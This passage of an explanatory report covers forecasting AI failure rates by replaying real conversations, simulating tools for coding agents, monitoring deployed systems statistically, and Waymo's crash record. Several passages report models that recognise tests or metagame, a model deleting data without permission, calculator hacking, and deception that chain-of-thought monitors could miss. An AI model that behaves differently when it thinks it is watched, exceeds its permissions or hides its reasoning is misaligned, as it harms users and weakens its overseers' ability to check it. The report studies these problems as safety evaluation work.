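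### How often models recognise tests and replays

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also had a language model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for metagaming and for statements that it was being tested.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
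|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The figures for traditional tests in the second row cover only alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Many tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

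The method of classifying conversations comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues. Williams and colleagues say their results for traditional tests agree with this earlier work. That agreement is useful because much of the other evidence comes from OpenAI or researchers working with the company.

The similar figures of 5.1% and 5.4% show that replayed conversations do not look like traditional tests. But the classifier did not compare replays with real use directly, so a model might still be able to tell them apart. The other two measures would miss any recognition the model does not express in its chain of thought.

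The figures for GPT-5.2 may not apply to newer models either. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the study that models did not seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. It later warned in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial, and that models are getting better at noticing them. OpenAI also lists models' awareness of tests as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the next version's safety report, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

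### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when a model can act as well as reply. A coding agent may edit files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times during a task, and each result affects what it does next. It may be impossible to recreate the exact state of every system the agent used, and giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

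Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. They replayed tasks from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the results of identical actions and recreate temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely
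- a database of earlier actions and their results
- read-only versions of network services.

A language model checked the realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and choosing the one it judged to be real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. But a better detector might find differences that this one missed. In a similar check for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a newer model chose the simulated continuation only 42% of the time.

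The GPT-5.6 report also provides some evidence that the forecasts for agents are useful. In replays, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took seriously harmful actions that users would not expect, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. It cautions that employees and customers use the model differently, so these results do not directly measure the risk to customers.

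### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside a company usually cannot see its users' conversations. To test whether public conversations could be used instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 from WildChat. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations.

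The forecasts were less accurate than those made from recent OpenAI conversations, differing from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. They correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts could help an outside researcher find large differences between models, but they are too inaccurate to check most claims about a specific rate.

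Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought, which can reveal, for example, that the model's reasoning identified a claim as false. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours, such as deception, rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though chance could explain the difference. Since WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, it may work less well for other companies' models. The study also does not show that public conversations would work for agents that use many tools.

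### What the forecasts can miss

Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in a replay. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

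New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common still for the audit to find them reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. The evidence that replay can reveal new kinds before release is limited to one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues applied the audit retrospectively to a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found this behaviour.

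Replaying old conversations also cannot show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can work on a task for days, users may give it tasks that appear nowhere in the records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Such tasks are part of the unseen mass discussed earlier, which replaying more old conversations would not reduce.

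A forecast can match the later measurement even when the grader used for both makes errors. Suppose 5 in 100,000 replies are harmful, but the grader also wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The forecast and the later measurement would agree at 25 in 100,000, and both would be five times too high. Comparing the two therefore tests only the replay, and people still have to check a sample of the grader's decisions.

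OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.5 suggested that fabricated facts had become more common. The company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had led the grader to flag harmless replies, and it planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objected that a developer should assume the worst case until it has investigated such a flaw.

Graders can also have trouble with unfamiliar behaviour. In tests for the GPT-5.5 report, the model that monitors OpenAI's coding agents gave a serious rating to 97.6% of known serious cases. OpenAI then removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new kind of misbehaviour. Fewer than half of the serious cases still received a serious rating, although 95% received at least the next level down. The drop matters because OpenAI's staff mainly review the higher-rated cases. Some graders also rely on the chain of thought,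 so they may miss deception if later models reveal less of their reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The study also left out much of the use of OpenAI's models. It covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Apart from the separate experiment with coding agents, it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, Codex, other companies' applications and conversations with attached files. Suppose the included conversations account for two-thirds of replies and have 30 failures per 100,000 replies, while the rest have 90. The overall rate would be 50 per 100,000, even if the forecast of 30 was right for the conversations it covered. On the other hand, the forecasts describe the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, which may block some harmful replies before users see them.

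Williams and colleagues evaluated their own company's models with data that outsiders can't inspect. They reported a hypothesis that failed and corrected errors that had favoured their method, which makes their account more credible. But readers still have to trust their choice of conversations and graders.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts made this way. In April 2026, it described those for GPT-5.5 as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, when it published its GPT-5.6 report, it considered the method more thoroughly validated. It forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy and that prohibited content overall would be about as common as with GPT-5.5.

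OpenAI compared a replay by GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay by GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's rates in actual use, so that errors affecting both replays equally would cancel out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not adjust for testing many kinds of content, so ten such tests would produce up to one false alarm on average.

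OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviours. Chance could explain most of the errors for prohibited content, but it could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviours.

However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. In April, it estimated GPT-5.5's harassment rate at 56 in 100,000 replies. In July, it found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose forecast was 8.6 in 100,000. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore probably came from changes in the measurements. A developer who wants to check a forecast has to keep the old simulation and graders, even after building better ones.

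Other companies also simulate use before release, but not necessarily to forecast failure rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system the bank Nubank uses to test customer-service agents with simulated tool responses. The system can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank uses it to screen out bad versions and relies on live tests with customers to decide what to release. No group outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasting study, and an exact replication would require access to OpenAI's private conversations.

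## Limited release and updating the estimate in operation

In a limited release, a developer gives the system to a small share of users, or runs it in one city, and expands only if the results are good enough. The cases come from real use, so the evaluator needs no density ratios for them. The small scale also limits the harm if the system is worse than expected.

### How fast a release can grow

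Suppose the first 10,000 uses produce no severe failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the severe-failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, the next 100,000 uses would produce about 30 severe failures.

If a stage of n uses has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. At that rate, a next stage g times as large would have 3g expected failures, whatever the value of n. Growing tenfold therefore risks about 30 failures, whether from 1,000 uses to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million, while doubling risks about 6. Doubling takes longer, however, because going from a stage of 1,000 uses to one of a million takes ten doublings but only three tenfold steps.

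These figures assume that later uses resemble earlier ones. Volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than later users, and a developer can avoid that difference by choosing the first users at random. Random selection doesn't correct for differences in time or place. A summer release, for example, includes no driving on icy roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service in Phoenix in 2020 and in Los Angeles in 2023. It reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, so a forecast for Los Angeles based on the Phoenix rate would be about a third too low.

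### Checking the results every day

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. Suppose an operator recalculates it daily from all the results so far, the failure rate never changes, and there are plenty of failures. The interval will exclude the true rate at least once in the first 10 days about 19% of the time, and in the first 100 days about 37% of the time. An operator who responds to each exclusion with an alarm will raise many false alarms.

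Checking the results repeatedly also makes it too easy to declare a system safe. Suppose an operator will expand the release once the upper bound falls to 0.03%. That takes 10,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the operator continues to about 15,800 uses, and if a second occurs, to about 21,000. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 0.03% has a 9.4% chance of passing at one of these points, compared with 5% for a single check.

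A confidence sequence avoids both problems. It is a series of intervals that all contain the true rate, at every moment of looking, with a probability of at least 95%. The simplest version uses the union bound and allows day t an error chance of 5%/(t(t + 1)). The allowances are 2.5% on the first day and 0.83% on the second, and they never add up to more than 5%. With 1,000 uses a day and no failures, the upper bound on day 10 is:

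ln(10 × 11/0.05) / 10,000 = 0.077%

A bound calculated only once, on day 10, would be 0.030%. The difference is the price of being able to look every day.

Sharper methods treat monitoring as a series of bets. An observer starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. Each failure doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The observer can check after every use and raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm comes after an average of 770 to 940 uses. To get a confidence sequence, the observer runs such a bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose bets have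 not reached 20 dollars.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) apply this idea to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their method compares an upper bound on the test risk with a lower confidence sequence for the operational risk, and raises a warning when the lower bound on operational risk exceeds the upper bound on test risk by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper bound on test risk is 2% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the warning comes when the lower bound on operational risk passes 3%. Unlike a shift detector, this method ignores changes that do no harm. It needs correct answers for some of the operational cases, though they can arrive late and in batches.

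A failure rate averaged over all use since release is also slow to reflect a recent change. If a system fails on 1% of its first 100,000 uses and 5% of the next 10,000, the overall rate is only 1.4%. The operator can start a new sequence each month, as long as all the sequences share the 5% allowance.

### Late, missing and unreported failures

Operators often learn about failures long after they happen. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) published crash data that ended in March on 12 June 2025. This delay makes a growing service look safer than it is. Suppose a service has 10,000 uses in its first month and 20,000 in its second, a true failure rate of 0.1%, and failure reports that arrive a month late. By the end of the second month, about 30 failures have occurred, but the operator knows of only about 10. Dividing those 10 by all 30,000 uses gives 0.033%, a third of the true rate.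 Dividing them by the first month's 10,000 uses gives the correct rate but leaves out the second month.

Users don't report every failure to the operator. If they report only one severe failure in five, 10,000 uses without a report put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate, not 0.03%. The operator can estimate the reporting rate by auditing a random sample of uses, although the sample may contain too few severe failures to give a useful estimate.

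Near misses occur sooner and more often than failures, but they predict failures only if the ratio of failures to near misses stays the same. Suppose a delivery robot has 50 near misses per million trips and one collision for every 100 near misses, or 0.5 collisions per million trips. An update halves the near misses but makes the robot brake later, so there is now one collision for every 25 near misses. Collisions double to 1 per million trips even though the operator's main warning sign has improved. A rise in near misses is more useful as a warning than a fall is as evidence of safety.

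### Estimating risk at runtime without labels

If correct answers take too long to arrive, an operator can track how many inputs look unfamiliar. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, combine a shift detector with accuracy figures measured in advance:

accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on familiar inputs + s × accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

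Here s is the share of recent inputs that are unfamiliar. The detector makes mistakes, so the method corrects the share that the detector flags, as in the earlier estimate of how many of a clinic's patients were sick. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar images, wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, and flags 24% of recent images overall. Then s is (24% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 20%. If the classifier is right on 91% of familiar images and 31% of unfamiliar ones, as in one of the study's collections of wildlife photographs, its estimated accuracy is 79%.

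The operator must choose how many recent inputs to include. With 100 independent inputs, the typical chance error in s is about 6 percentage points in this example. With 1,000, it is about 2 points, but the estimate takes longer to reflect a change.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated periods of use on five image collections, varying how often unfamiliar images appeared. According to their abstract, the method's accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points, but their conclusion describes average errors ranging "upwards of 0.1", so 10 points is not a firm limit. When unfamiliar images were common, the estimates were often at least ten times as accurate as assuming that accuracy would stay at its test level, but they were usually no better when such images were rare.

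The main weakness is the use of a single accuracy figure for all unfamiliar inputs. A network that outlined polyps (growths) in bowel images succeeded on 74% of images from one outside collection and 33% from another, so s alone can't determine its accuracy. Most of the simulations also used batches of images that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and errors were much larger when batches contained both.

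The method can also estimate costs. In an example based on American medical prices, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put the cost per patient at $635 for a correct result, $6,735 for a missed polyp, and about $1,925 if a clinician examines every case. A system without a detector costs more than having a clinician examine every case when it fails on more than about 21% of patients (635 + 0.21 × 6,100 ≈ 1,925). In their simulation, this happened once unfamiliar images made up about 40% of use. A system that passed flagged images to a clinician remained cheaper than full clinician review until unfamiliar images made up about 90% of use. However, the method substantially underestimated the cost of the system without a detector when unfamiliar images were very common, which is when an operator would most need the estimate.

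### What earlier evidence is worth after a change

A new software version has its own failure rate, and so does a system deployed in a new city. Pooling the old results with the new ones assumes that nothing important changed, but ignoring the old results loses relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise by extending conservative Bayesian inference to two failure rates, the old and the new.

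The evaluator states two beliefs. One is the earlier belief, held with 90% confidence before road testing, that the old version is 100 times safer than a human driver. The other is a level of confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior then divides the probability among these cases:

- Both versions meet the design target (probability φ − 10%).
- Both versions are just worse than a human driver (10%).
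- The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than a human driver (1 − φ).

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no testing. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the evaluator had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a comparison for the new one.

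More evidence about the old version can make the new one harder to approve. With φ at 80%, the formula requires about 167 million miles from the new version if the old one has driven a billion miles without a death, but 258 million if the old one has driven 10 billion. The longer record suggests that the old version is almost perfect, and the least favourable prior combines an almost perfect old version with a bad new one.

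The same calculation applies to a move to a city that the evaluator believes is no more dangerous. In both cases, the answer depends heavily on φ, and 99% is a high value to claim. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, justifying it would take 98 earlier updates, none of which made the car less safe. Few developers could show that none of those updates increased the risk of death.

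### Waymo's record on the road

Driverless taxis now provide the largest public record of a safety-critical learned system in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
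| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These are the company's own calculations from crash reports that federal rules require. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's summary of that paper reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The latest figures are 96% and 93%, so the reductions have barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

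*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data. It finds the same pattern for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but its method can't show how often the cars crash.

### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

The benchmark has to represent human drivers on the roads Waymo's cars use. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. An evaluator would use the same reweighting to correct a test whose mix of cases differs from real use.

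Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark for it is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. If the fleet has 1.2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 57% below the human average and 75% below the right benchmark.

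Waymo also multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by 1/0.68, or 1.47, to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, so it has to count human-driven vehicles the same way. If two cars crash into each other after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles, but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles.

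The adjustment doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also compares Waymo with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison without correcting for unreported crashes. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the 736 incidents left after exclusions, 22% were definitely or possibly reportable. The table gives the results for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

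| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The human total reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo drives. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each area lowers the benchmark to about 3.8, but the reduction is still 67%. Austin's two crashes are too few to estimate the rate there with any confidence.

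Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. The remaining factor of about 3.6 probably comes largely from Waymo giving more weight to the busiest streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo's own vehicles, at 0.31 per million miles compared with Waymo's 0.67. Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 76%, and Waymo's give 90%. Both reductions are large, but the 90% figure also depends on how Waymo adjusted the benchmark.

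### Which claims the mileage can support

The overall reduction in injuries is far too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If two of the unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

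The numbers are even smaller for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. The benchmark predicts 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. Its total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways. Local data from the IIHS study allow a rough comparison. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, which would happen 33% of the time at the human rate. At that rate, about 6 fatal crashes would be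 expected over 271 million miles. One or none would be significant evidence of a lower rate, while two would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level.

The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles, and covers no cities with much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These results could not support a claim about other kinds of road.

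Waymo's overall crash record also can't show whether the latest software is as safe as the last version, because it pools all versions. If the injury crash rate doubled over the most recent 50 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. The change would be easy to see in those miles alone, which would have about 67 injury crashes instead of 34. But a doubling in serious injuries would raise the expected number in those miles from about 0.6 to 1.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Waymo says it evaluates each new version by other methods before release, then uses the crash record to check that those methods work.

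### What critics say

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection from Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This is a fair criticism of what the numbers leave out, but it gives no reason to doubt the injury rates.

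Other critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo collaborated on the insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent.

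Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 31 of which involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone inside. Empty cars therefore explain part of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the lower overall crash rate or Waymo's similar reduction in airbag deployments.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Infobae also quotes his warning that federal data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read every description, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its former competitor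 Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were definitely or possibly reportable before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but the researchers could not calculate a rate without mileage figures. They recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month, location and mode of operation.
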